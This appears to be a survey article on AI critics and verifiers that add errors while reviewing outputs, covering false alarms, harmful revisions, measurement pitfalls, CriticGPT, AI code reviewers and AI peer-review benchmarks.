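# Critics that introduce errors while correcting AI outputs

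## What counts as an error introduced by a critic, and how it is measured

A critic is a person or model that examines an AI output and says what is wrong with it. A critic that also gives a verdict or a score is usually called a verifier. Critics catch many real mistakes, but they sometimes add their own. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a simple case. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, correctly counted 17 circles in an olympiad geometry problem. The same model then reviewed the solution and rejected it, using the nine-point circle, which passes through nine special points of a triangle, to argue that the true count must be smaller. It then revised its answer to 7.

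Developers still use critics because people cannot read everything that AI systems now write, and this is clearest in software. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational company. They report that AI writes code faster than people can review it. Many of these developers had AI reviewers, but those who used them did not report less trouble keeping up.

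Critics can also supply the reward from which another model learns, because human labels are expensive and often arrive late, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A mistaken judge then rewards flawed reasoning or withholds reward from good answers. In other systems, the critic's verdicts determine what gets rewritten. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer cardiology questions and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, check each claim against passages from European guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that the checker had refuted. AI reviewers now comment on scientific papers too, and a flaw they invent could count against publication.

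### Five ways to add an error

The most familiar error a critic introduces is the hallucinated problem, where the critic asserts something untrue about the output, such as a bug that the code does not have. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, gave 21 research-level proofs to several verifiers and found that models with ordinary prompts reported nonexistent logical gaps in valid proofs. For AI reviewers of scientific papers, *PRISM* (2026) put the hallucinated share of reported flaws at about 3.6% for one system and 16.2% for another. All the hallucinated flaws were minor.

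A critic can also reach the right verdict for a false reason. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example in which a verifier marks a wrong answer to a counting problem as incorrect, then ends its feedback by calling the answer "actually correct". A test that scores only verdicts counts this as a success, but the feedback doesn't help whoever has to repair the answer and may lead them to change the wrong step. The problem is common in mathematics. When Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) required a sound reason as well as a correct verdict in *AdvancedMathBench*, models' average score for rejecting invalid proofs was 12.3 points lower than when only verdicts were scored.

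A harmful revision replaces a right answer with a wrong one. It usually starts from a false report, but a false report doesn't always cause harm, because the writer may ignore the critic. In Tanveer's experiment, the self-reviewer rejected 18 correct answers. The writer made three of them worse and left the other 15 unchanged. Counting only the damaged answers would make this critic look much safer than it was. Writers that comply more readily do more harm. The cardiology checker rejected 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guidelines, and 15 of them were wrong after the rewrite. Studies of revision usually report both a harm rate, the share of initially correct answers that revision makes wrong, and a recovery rate, the share of initially wrong answers that it makes right.

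A critic can also make a false "correction" by presenting an untrue statement as fact, whether or not the original was right. *Features as Rewards* (2026) includes an example about Dmitri Ivanovsky's 1892 paper on the mosaic disease of tobacco. A model names the wrong journal, stops to check itself, and gives another journal with volume and page numbers. That citation is also wrong, since the paper appeared in the bulletin of the St. Petersburg academy. A harm rate would not count this mistake because the original answer was already wrong, but the reader now has a new falsehood that appears to have been checked.

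The hardest case to score is when a critic presents a contested claim, one on which competent checkers disagree, as settled. One proof in Sun's collection inverts the diagonal entries of a matrix. Sun's verifier objected, since the definition in the problem allows zeros there, which would make the step invalid. Specialists had passed the proof because they take it for granted that matrices of this type have no zeros on the diagonal.

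In medicine the disagreement is often between documents. Masimov and colleagues audited all 606 claims that their checker refuted on its first pass. They found 284 real errors and 235 mistakes by the checker. Of the other 87 claims, 50 were supported by another source and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. If only the 284 count as real problems, 47% of the refutations were right. The figure is 61% if the 87 also count as real problems, and 55% if they are excluded. The 235 are also open to some doubt, because the team's clinician confirmed only the labels for real errors, and a stronger model that saw the same passages also refuted 113 of the 235.

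A nitpick is a true but trivial complaint, such as one about notation or about a line that any competent reader could fill in. Because it is true, it does not count as an introduced error, but somebody still has to read it and decide that it does not matter. *ConceptRM* (2026) links large numbers of trivial review comments to alert fatigue among programmers and to wasted time. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which used AI verifiers for economic theory, reports that demands for needless generality had to be sorted out by hand, and regards that sorting as a possible source of error.

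A nitpick becomes a false alarm when the critic rejects sound work because of it. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), a verifier accepts a result as correct but still marks the step wrong for using a decimal approximation. Such rejections can make up most of a strict critic's errors. In the test by Kong and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like conventional omissions.

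### False alarms, misses and the trouble with "false positive"

A false alarm is a report of a problem where none exists. A miss is a real error that the critic passes over or accepts. Researchers turn the counts into rates:

- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the critic wrongly flags.
- Recall is the share of real errors that the critic reports.
- Precision is the share of the critic's reported problems that are real.

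Tanveer's experiment shows how far these can diverge. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 problems and solved 52 correctly. Different reviewers, including Gemini itself and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, then judged all 100 solutions. The precision figures below are calculated from Tanveer's counts.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
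|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (self-review) | 41 | 18 | 85% | 35% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 56% | 2% | 96% |

Self-review had much higher recall than gpt-oss-20b, but gpt-oss-20b raised final accuracy more, from 52% to 64%. Self-review raised it to 58%, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. A usage limit cut off 16% of the reviews by gpt-oss-20b, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances, so its measured recall and false-alarm rate may both be too low.

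The original papers use "false positive" in two opposite senses, depending on whether the "positive" is an error that the critic has found or an answer that it has approved. Sun uses the term for a valid proof that the verifier rejects, while Kong and colleagues, who also study proofs, use it for an invalid proof that the verifier accepts. Elasky and colleagues study debate, where a judge decides after reading the arguments of AI debaters, and they also use the term for the endorsement of a wrong answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of solutions in which experts have marked the errors, treats correct solutions as the positive class.

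The choice of positive class also reverses the other statistics. Kong and colleagues give Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, a true-positive rate of 96.4%, meaning that it accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 3.6%, and it caught only 37.9% of the invalid proofs. Because "true-positive rate" is another name for recall, a reader could mistake the 96.4% for the share of invalid proofs caught. The terms "false alarm" and "miss" avoid this confusion.

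### One critic, two kinds of material

Precision depends on the share of answers that are wrong, as well as on the critic's skill. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a critic has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and about 48 of the 950 correct ones, so its precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong, is about 46%.

Now give the same critic 1,000 answers of which 300 are wrong. It makes 240 true reports and 35 false ones, and its precision is about 87%. In general, if *p* is the share of answers that are wrong, *R* the recall and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

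precision = *Rp* / (*Rp* + *F*(1 − *p*)).

With the values above, most of the critic's reports are false when fewer than about 59 answers in 1,000 are wrong. To reach 90% precision on the batch with 50 wrong answers, the critic would need a false-alarm rate below 0.5%.

The same critic can therefore look good or bad depending on what it reviews, and it will look worse as the models it checks improve, even if its recall and false-alarm rate don't change. Revision has the same problem. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) explains that a model that starts out mostly right has many correct answers to spoil and few wrong ones to fix, so a small harm rate can cancel a much larger recovery rate. Results from *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science benchmark, fit this pattern. Self-correction lowered accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones.

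### Why the rates do not average

Researchers measure critics' errors in different ways. Some ask experts to judge each of a critic's comments, which measures precision but not recall, unless the experts also check what the critic passed over. Others plant errors in a text and count how many the critic finds. This measures recall but leaves precision uncertain. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests AI paper reviewers with planted errors, acknowledges that a comment on an unaltered passage may be a hallucination or may identify a flaw already in the text.

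Natural errors pose a similar difficulty. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested verifiers on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, and counted a report as false if it matched no known correction. Some of those reports may concern real errors nobody had noted, so the measured precision is a lower bound.

Testing a critic on work with no planted errors measures its false-alarm rate directly, provided that the work is sound. *MMPCBench* (2026) found ambiguities and contradictions in some items that its source data labeled as correct, and kept only the items that two validators approved. Other researchers compare answers before and after correction, audit human fact-checkers, or test how AI fact-checks affect readers' beliefs. Debate experiments test whether an opposing critic misleads the judge. Other studies test meta-critics, which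 check another critic's report.

Averaging all these results would be meaningless because they are shares of different things. In the cardiology study, a clinician read 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing the verdicts, and from this sample Masimov and colleagues estimate a "miss rate" of 3.2%. This is the share of accepted claims that are wrong. The checker accepted 14,274 claims, so the estimate implies that about 450 errors got through. It correctly flagged 284 errors, so its estimated recall is about 39%, although the sample is small enough that the true value could lie anywhere from about 23% to 75%. In a planted-error test, where the miss rate is the share of errors overlooked, the same checker would have a miss rate of about 61%.

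## Critiques checked by experts, comment by comment

The most direct way to learn how often a critic is wrong is to have experts read each critique beside the work it criticizes and mark the false statements. Experts can catch errors that no answer key lists in advance, such as a warning about a security hole in code that has none. The resulting measure of precision depends on how well the experts can tell false complaints from true ones.

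### CriticGPT

The best-known study of this kind, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), tested CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. William Saunders and colleagues had earlier trained models to point out flaws in answers so that people could judge them better, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). The 2024 study applied the idea to larger models and more realistic programming tasks. CriticGPT is a GPT-4 model that was trained through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. It reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and attaches a comment to each.

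To get code with known errors, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI asked the contractors to make sure that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries. A separate test set contained bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had already noticed. These were easier to spot and less severe than the inserted bugs.

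Contractors then saw four critiques of the same code side by side. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one, and in the evaluation nobody rated their own. They rated separately, on scales from 1 to 7, whether each critique pointed out the known bug, missed any clear and severe problem, contained at least one nitpick, and contained at least one "fake problem". A single grade would have hidden these differences. A critique that correctly describes a serious bug but adds one false claim may be worth more than one that makes two minor but true points.

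The human critiques came from the same pool of contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time. But the models also reported nonexistent problems much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT. Some contractors edited drafts by CriticGPT, often deleting comments and seldom adding any. They reported nonexistent problems more often than unaided people but less often than the model alone.

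McAleese and colleagues published the rates of fake problems only as a bar chart, without the percentages. They write that the "absolute rate is still quite high" for nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. The chart also shows rates per critique rather than per comment, which makes long critiques look worse. CriticGPT made four comments per critique on average. If each comment independently had a 90% chance of being true, about 34% of four-comment critiques would contain at least one false comment.

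Contractors working alone made fewer comments, which may partly explain their better record. But brevity doesn't explain why the mixed teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT, since their critiques were about as complete. This suggests the contractors deleted false comments more readily than true ones.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

Critiques that make more claims catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance with a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which works without retraining the critic. It uses a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how contractors would rank critiques.

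1. The program adds to the critique the marker that opens a quotation. This forces the critic to quote a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end-of-text signal from each of the two and adds the quotation marker again, which forces a further comment. The critic writes four continuations of each.
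4. After four rounds there are 28 candidates: four from the opening round and eight from each round after it.
5. The program picks the candidate with the highest total of reward score plus a bonus for every passage quoted.

A larger bonus per comment lets more doubtful comments through. Suppose one candidate critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, while another has five comments and a score of 0.4 because some of its additions look weak. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9, but with a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6.

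In the experiments, four settings of the bonus produced critiques with two to five comments on average. Longer critiques were more complete but had more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting would train the best models, because finding out would take a separate round of data collection and training for each. The reward model was trained on contractors' rankings, so it can penalize only the kinds of false comment that contractors tended to notice.

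### Answers that a person had rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

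This is good evidence that people overlook real flaws, but the gap between 24% and 6% overstates how much a critique helps a reader. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which were probably worse than average. In the other 76% of cases, the critic had reported a problem that the contractors did not consider serious. Some of those reports must have been false alarms and others true but minor, and the paper does not separate them.

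Some of the 24% may be mistakes too. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary of the same research, says that trainers sometimes mislabel an answer after reading about a hallucinated problem, but not how often. In one task, McAleese and colleagues could check contractors' judgments against test suites. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two competition programs was correct, and could not run the code. Critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy.

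### Code reviewers in daily use

CriticGPT worked on short snippets. AI reviewers now comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, and false comments there waste programmers' time. In one example from *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a change makes a program fetch a user's record in the background instead of waiting for it. The AI reviewer warns of SQL injection, an attack that inserts malicious commands into a database query, although the change doesn't touch any database query.

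Early results were poor. On *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of code review, one reviewer built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a precision of just under 10%, and some systems averaged more than seven false positives per pull request. The true precision may be higher, because the benchmark counts a comment as correct only if it matches a recorded issue. But eight expert developers who read AI reviews for *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) also criticized some as irrelevant or completely incorrect. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models also often reject code that meets its requirements.

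OpenAI designed its next reviewer around this problem. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they gave up some recall on purpose, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. They want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

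Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is worth making only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. If fixing a nitpick saves just 5 minutes, the comment wastes time even when it is certainly correct.

GPT-5 also caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when Trębacz and colleagues gave it access to the whole repository and let it run code. Special training improved it further. Human raters checked the models' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, but the shares of incorrect comments again appear only in a chart.

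The figures from daily use are more precise, but they measure how users respond to comments. Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments, and over 80% of the reactions users leave on comments are positive. On pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, 46% of comments lead to a change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents look for bugs and then check the candidates to filter out false ones. Anthropic engineers mark less than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect.

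None of these numbers measures precision as defined here. A programmer may ignore a correct comment for lack of time, or change correct code because a false comment sounded convincing. An engineer has to notice that a finding is false and then make the effort to mark it as incorrect, so the real share of false findings at Anthropic could be well above 1%. Still, a reviewer that was wrong most of the time would be unlikely to get such reactions, so the deployed tools have probably improved a good deal on the benchmark results of early 2025.

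That improvement depends on who runs the critic and how much they filter. The open-source project curl used to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) recounts that AI-generated reports pushed the share curl could confirm below 5%, and that curl closed the program permanently.

### Reviews of scientific papers

Specialists have checked AI critics most thoroughly in peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 comments on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The comments came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. A comment counted as correct if its main point was right and clearly stated.

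*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combined these ratings with two older collections into a benchmark called ReviewFact, which holds 9,267 comments on 217 papers. A comment counts as false only if it makes a factual claim about the paper that the paper does not support. By this standard, 4.8% of the comments on natural language processing (NLP) papers were false, as were 2.5% of the comments on natural science papers.

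*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.0 Flash instead of experts to check the claims in reviews of 30 papers from a machine-learning conference. The model looked only for clear fabrications.

| Ratings | What counts as an error | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Main point wrong or unclear | 7.7% of comments by each paper's top-rated reviewer, 20.9% by the lowest-rated | 13.8% to 18.1% of comments, depending on the model |
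| Song and colleagues, NLP part | Comment misstates the paper | 4.6% of comments (278 of 6,061) | 7.4% of comments (30 of 405) |
| Duarte and colleagues | Clear fabrication about the paper | 0.32 per review | 0.03 to 0.17 per review, depending on the model |

The rates differ so much mainly because most wrong comments are errors of judgment. A reviewer may describe a paper accurately and still exaggerate a small weakness or ask for something unreasonable. Song and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort 178 rejected comments by the written reasons Kim's scientists had given for rejecting them. It classed 65 as factual errors, 92 as errors of judgment, and 21 as unclear. Two of the researchers repeated the sorting independently and largely agreed with GPT-5.5's results.

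Those 65 comments are all the errors in the natural-science part of ReviewFact. But the scientists had rejected 342 comments in all, nearly half of them without a written reason. If factual errors were as common among the unexplained rejections as among the explained ones, the true share in the natural sciences would be closer to 4% than 2.5%. People wrote 40 of the 65 false comments and models wrote 25, but this material has nearly twice as many human comments as AI ones, so the two error rates are close.

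Of the 308 errors in the NLP part, 149 are misreadings of what the paper does, and 145 are complaints that something is missing when the paper contains it. One reviewer objected that a method was hard to reproduce because the authors had tested it only on Gopher, a model closed to the public, but the paper's appendix reports results with an openly available model. The other 14 comments made a baseless assertion about the paper or summarized it wrongly.

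The machine-learning part of ReviewFact has a much higher error rate, 46 of 216 comments (21%), but it measures something different. It includes only arguments, meaning comments that give reasons for a conclusion, and leaves out plain claims and questions. Graduate students rated each premise separately, and one false premise made the whole comment an error, so an argument with several premises had more chances to be counted as an error.

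The comparison between people and models is less settled than the CriticGPT results suggest. The higher AI rate in the NLP part rests on 30 errors, and the comments come from a collection published in 2024, so they provide little evidence about current models. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models. All three were wrong significantly more often than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, but none differed significantly from the lowest-rated. Three weaknesses accounted for most of the models' incorrect comments: limited knowledge of a subfield's conventions, failure to keep track of material across long papers and supplements, and exaggeration of minor issues.

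The AI reviewers' correct comments tended to be more significant than the human reviewers', though. The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's comments as correct, significant and well supported, against 48% of the top-rated human's. About a quarter of the AI comments raised a point that no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct, nearly the same share as for the other AI comments.

Duarte and colleagues had expected AI reviews to contain more fabrications than human ones, but found fewer. The AI reviews were also longer, with about 32 claims each against 23 for people, so the difference per claim is even larger. Duarte and colleagues suggest one explanation, that the models discuss papers more superficially and make fewer specific statements that could turn out false. The standard was also very lenient. Gemini was told to pass any claim that could plausibly come from a misunderstanding,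 and misunderstandings make up nearly half of the NLP errors in ReviewFact. The researchers checked the verdicts by hand and found them largely accurate, but 30 papers is a small sample. Their count is evidence that current models rarely make things up about a paper, but it doesn't show that the models read papers more accurately than people do.

### Picking out the false comments

If a model could reliably recognize false comments, reviewers and authors could use it to filter them out. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 each paper with one comment at a time and asked for the probability that the comment's main criticism was factually correct. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen false comment a lower score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. Guessing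 scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. GPT-5.5 scored 63.2 on the NLP reviews, 66.9 on machine learning and 67.8 on the natural sciences. Its NLP score means that it ranked more than a third of such pairs incorrectly, again counting ties as half.

In PremiseCheck, Song and colleagues' method, a language model rewrites the comment as a few explicit premises without seeing the paper. If the comment is a question, the premises state what the question takes for granted. A much cheaper model then checks each premise against the paper, and the comment receives the score of its lowest-scoring premise. The method was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 at half the cost.

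Rewriting a reviewer's comment as a premise also introduces errors. Song and colleagues examined 50 NLP comments that the experts considered correct but PremiseCheck had placed among the most suspicious. In 29 cases, the fault was in a premise that added to, redirected or blurred what the reviewer had said, so PremiseCheck had refuted a claim the reviewer did not make.

Few comments contain errors, so most of the comments that PremiseCheck flags are correct. Among the 5% of NLP comments it ranked as most likely to contain an error, errors were two to three times as common as in a random sample. Since 4.8% of all the comments contain an error, only about 10% to 14% of the flagged ones did. GPT-5.5, judging whole comments, flagged errors little better than random selection, although its AUROC was similar to PremiseCheck's. Song and colleagues therefore recommend that a person check each flagged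 comment, with the disputed premise shown.

### When the raters are wrong

Experts also disagree about which comments are false. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a second scientist rated the same 908 comments as the first on 27 of the 82 papers. The two scientists agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. But most comments are correct, so two raters who usually say "correct" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this and is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28.

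If both scientists rejected comments at about the same rate, these figures imply that when one called a comment incorrect, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time. Kim and colleagues rely instead on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is less sensitive to such lopsided data, and it gives 0.82. But that high value mostly reflects agreement about the correct comments, and counting false alarms depends on agreement about the incorrect ones. Random disagreement affects every reviewer's score, so the ranking of people and models may hold even if the error rates are off by several points.

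Song and colleagues found similar problems in the NLP labels. They examined 50 comments that the experts had marked as false but PremiseCheck had rated as fairly safe, and concluded that the expert's label was questionable in 20 of them. The checker and the expert already disagreed on these comments, so the share of questionable labels is surely lower across the whole set.

Obscure claims are the hardest to rate because contractors may be unable to tell whether they are true, which is partly why McAleese and colleagues inserted bugs. An inserted bug gives raters something definite to look for, and they agreed much more on whether a critique had found it than on the other questions. But it is little help in judging the rest of the critique, where the hallucinated problems are.

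One published example shows why individual comments are hard to check. CriticGPT reviews a short encryption program and objects to the name under which the program imports its encryption library. It also objects that the program discards an authentication tag, a code that reveals tampering. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but don't say which. A rater who doesn't know the library well may accept a false comment, which would make the critic's measured precision too high.

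The experts who labeled the NLP reviews had some help with this because they read the authors' replies first. Authors know their paper better than any reviewer and can point to the passage that refutes a false complaint, but they also have a reason to dispute true ones.

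## Critics tested on work with no planted errors

Experts who rate a critic's comments often disagree about which ones are false. In another kind of test, researchers know some of the errors in advance because they plant them in some copies of a finished piece of work, leaving another copy untouched. The critic reviews every copy without being told which is which. The researchers then measure how many planted errors it finds in the altered copies and how many problems it reports in the untouched one.

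### Why altered copies are not enough

In a test without clean copies, a critic that objected to every sentence would find 100% of the planted errors and outscore a careful reviewer that found 80% and made no false claims.

Counting how many planted errors a critic catches doesn't measure how often its other comments are wrong. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them with high reasoning effort and made 512 comments. Without the extra reasoning, it caught 66 and made 704 comments. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, caught 30 and made 125 comments. Litvak did not check whether the comments that didn't identify planted errors were right, so Reviewer3 could be the most precise of these systems or just the least thorough.

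Some researchers limit how many guesses count. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, asked models to rank the passages most likely to contain a planted error. GPT-5's top three passages included the error in 19.2% of cases, and its top ten did in 39.1%. Limiting guesses makes the scores comparable, but it doesn't show what a model would report about a sound paper.

### Twelve reviewers and thirty preprints

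*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test with clean copies. It used 15 preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all newer than the training data of the models used. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered copies with four errors each, one in citations, one in numerical statements, one in mathematics and one in general matters such as consistency. The errors were subtle, clear or blatant, and each combination of type and severity appeared once per paper. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 357 errors in all.

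A language model wrote each error as a single edit. A subtle numerical error changed 0.34 to 0.35 in an abstract but left the old value in the body of the paper. A blatant one changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140. A blatant citation error changed a cited upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons to a lower limit.

Six of the twelve reviewers were single calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model served as two reviewers, one given a one-sentence request for a referee report and the other given almost 6,000 words of instructions. Two more reviewers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one with each prompt. The other four were three publicly available reviewers and the team's own system, Skepthical.

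A panel of three models from different companies decided whether each review had found each planted error. Other checks, mostly by models, sorted the flags on the clean copies into real issues, false alarms and ambiguous cases. Zubeldia and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of these flags that were clearly false. This measure is closer to one minus precision than to a false-alarm rate, because it is a share of flags.

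| Reviewer | Planted errors found, astrophysics | Planted errors found, machine learning | Flags judged false, astrophysics | Flags judged false, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
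| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | not run | under 9% | not run |

The other two reviewers, OpenReviewer-8B and the PaperAudit-Bench detector, are small open models. They found less than 3% of the planted errors and had the highest shares of false flags.

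Most of the false shares are below 10%, but a critic can have a low false share and still miss most errors. Gemini with the one-sentence prompt was wrong in 3.5% of its flags on machine learning papers, but it found only 11.1% of the planted errors. The counts are also small. Skepthical's 2.8% is 3 false flags out of 106, so one more mistake would have raised it to 3.8%.

Reviewers generally found a larger share of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. In the astrophysics papers, the ten stronger systems together found 9% of the subtle citation errors and 24% of the blatant ones. General errors were an exception. In machine learning, the rates were 71% for subtle errors, 45% for clear ones and 81% for blatant ones. Subtle errors had a higher rate than clear ones because they were things like typos, which are easier to spot than a conflict between methods and results.

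### Why mathematics caused the most false alarms

Mathematics accounted for half of the false alarms in both astrophysics and machine learning. Across the stronger systems, 30% of the mathematics flags on clean astrophysics papers and 67% of those on clean machine learning papers were false, compared with 3% of the flags for general issues.

This is probably partly because real faults are more common in some parts of a paper than in others. Almost any manuscript contains a typo or a small inconsistency, so a general complaint is easy to get right. But most equations in a finished paper are correct, so false reports of errors in them easily outnumber true ones.

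The share of false flags also depended on the instructions. With the one-sentence prompt, the single-call models raised almost no flags about mathematics. Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word checklist that told the models which kinds of error to look for but gave little advice on how to check them. With the checklist, 17% to 27% of the single-call models' flags in astrophysics were false, compared with 1% to 9% with the one-sentence prompt and 3% to 6% with the long instructions. Most of the extra false flags concerned mathematics. It seems that models told to look for mathematical errors will report some, and that they need more detailed guidance to tell real errors from imagined ones.

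The checking method may also have widened the gap. Computer algebra can disprove a complaint about an equation, but a dubious general remark is harder to refute, and it did not count as false if the panel called it ambiguous.

### What the tools changed

Skepthical relies on tools more than any of the other reviewers. It has four modules that work on a paper at the same time:

- The citation module picks important statements that rest on other work, downloads the cited papers and has a model compare each statement with its source.
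- The mathematics module extracts the central equations. A model from a second company confirms that the test code matches the paper, and then computer algebra checks the equation and a units library checks its dimensions.
- The numerics module has two models list numerical statements independently, and keeps only those on which they agree. A third model reads the quoted passage and reports the number in it, without seeing the number that the first two reported. This step removes numbers that a model has misread or invented. Ordinary code then does the arithmetic.
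- The general module has models from three companies read the whole paper.

The effect of tools is clearest with Claude Code, because it can be compared with a single call to the same model under the same instructions. With the long instructions, a single call to Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors and 55% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics. The same model in Claude Code, where it could run programs, found 91% and 71%. The share of its flags that were false also fell, from 5.2% to 3.5%. In machine learning, that share fell from 11.5% to 6.8%, although detection barely changed.

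Access to tools alone did not help. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code wrote no scripts when checking the astrophysics papers. In both fields it found fewer errors than the single call, and a higher share of its flags were false. Even with the long instructions, it never downloaded a cited astrophysics paper, though it could have.

Skepthical has to download the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, where no other system in the main comparison found more than 27%. In machine learning, however, it found 53% and Claude Code found 60%. The models seem to have memorized enough of that field's literature to detect many misattributions without looking up the papers.

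The clean copies mattered most in comparing Skepthical with GPT-5.5 when GPT-5.5 had the short checklist. Skepthical found 70.6% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning, while GPT-5.5 found 68.9% and 76.1%, so the two would have looked about equal in a test that used only altered copies. But on the clean copies, 17.1% of GPT-5.5's flags in astrophysics and 21.4% in machine learning were false, compared with 2.8% and 4.0% of Skepthical's.

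However, a weakness of this comparison is that Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematics flags were false. Flags that this module had raised were likely to pass its second check, an advantage that other reviewers' flags didn't have.

### Models that object too rarely

Critics do not always report too much. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave 11 models requests for recommendations, along with the user's history and a catalog of items. One part of the study used 400 pairs of requests that differed only in one faulty premise. In one pair, a reader asks about a book from The New Press, the publisher listed in the catalog, and the altered request names Harvard University Press instead.

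The models objected in 24 of their 4,400 answers to the clean requests, a false-alarm rate of 0.55%. They identified the fault in 2,176 of their 4,400 answers to the altered requests, or 49.45%. At these rates, more than four out of five objections would be justified even if only one request in twenty were faulty.

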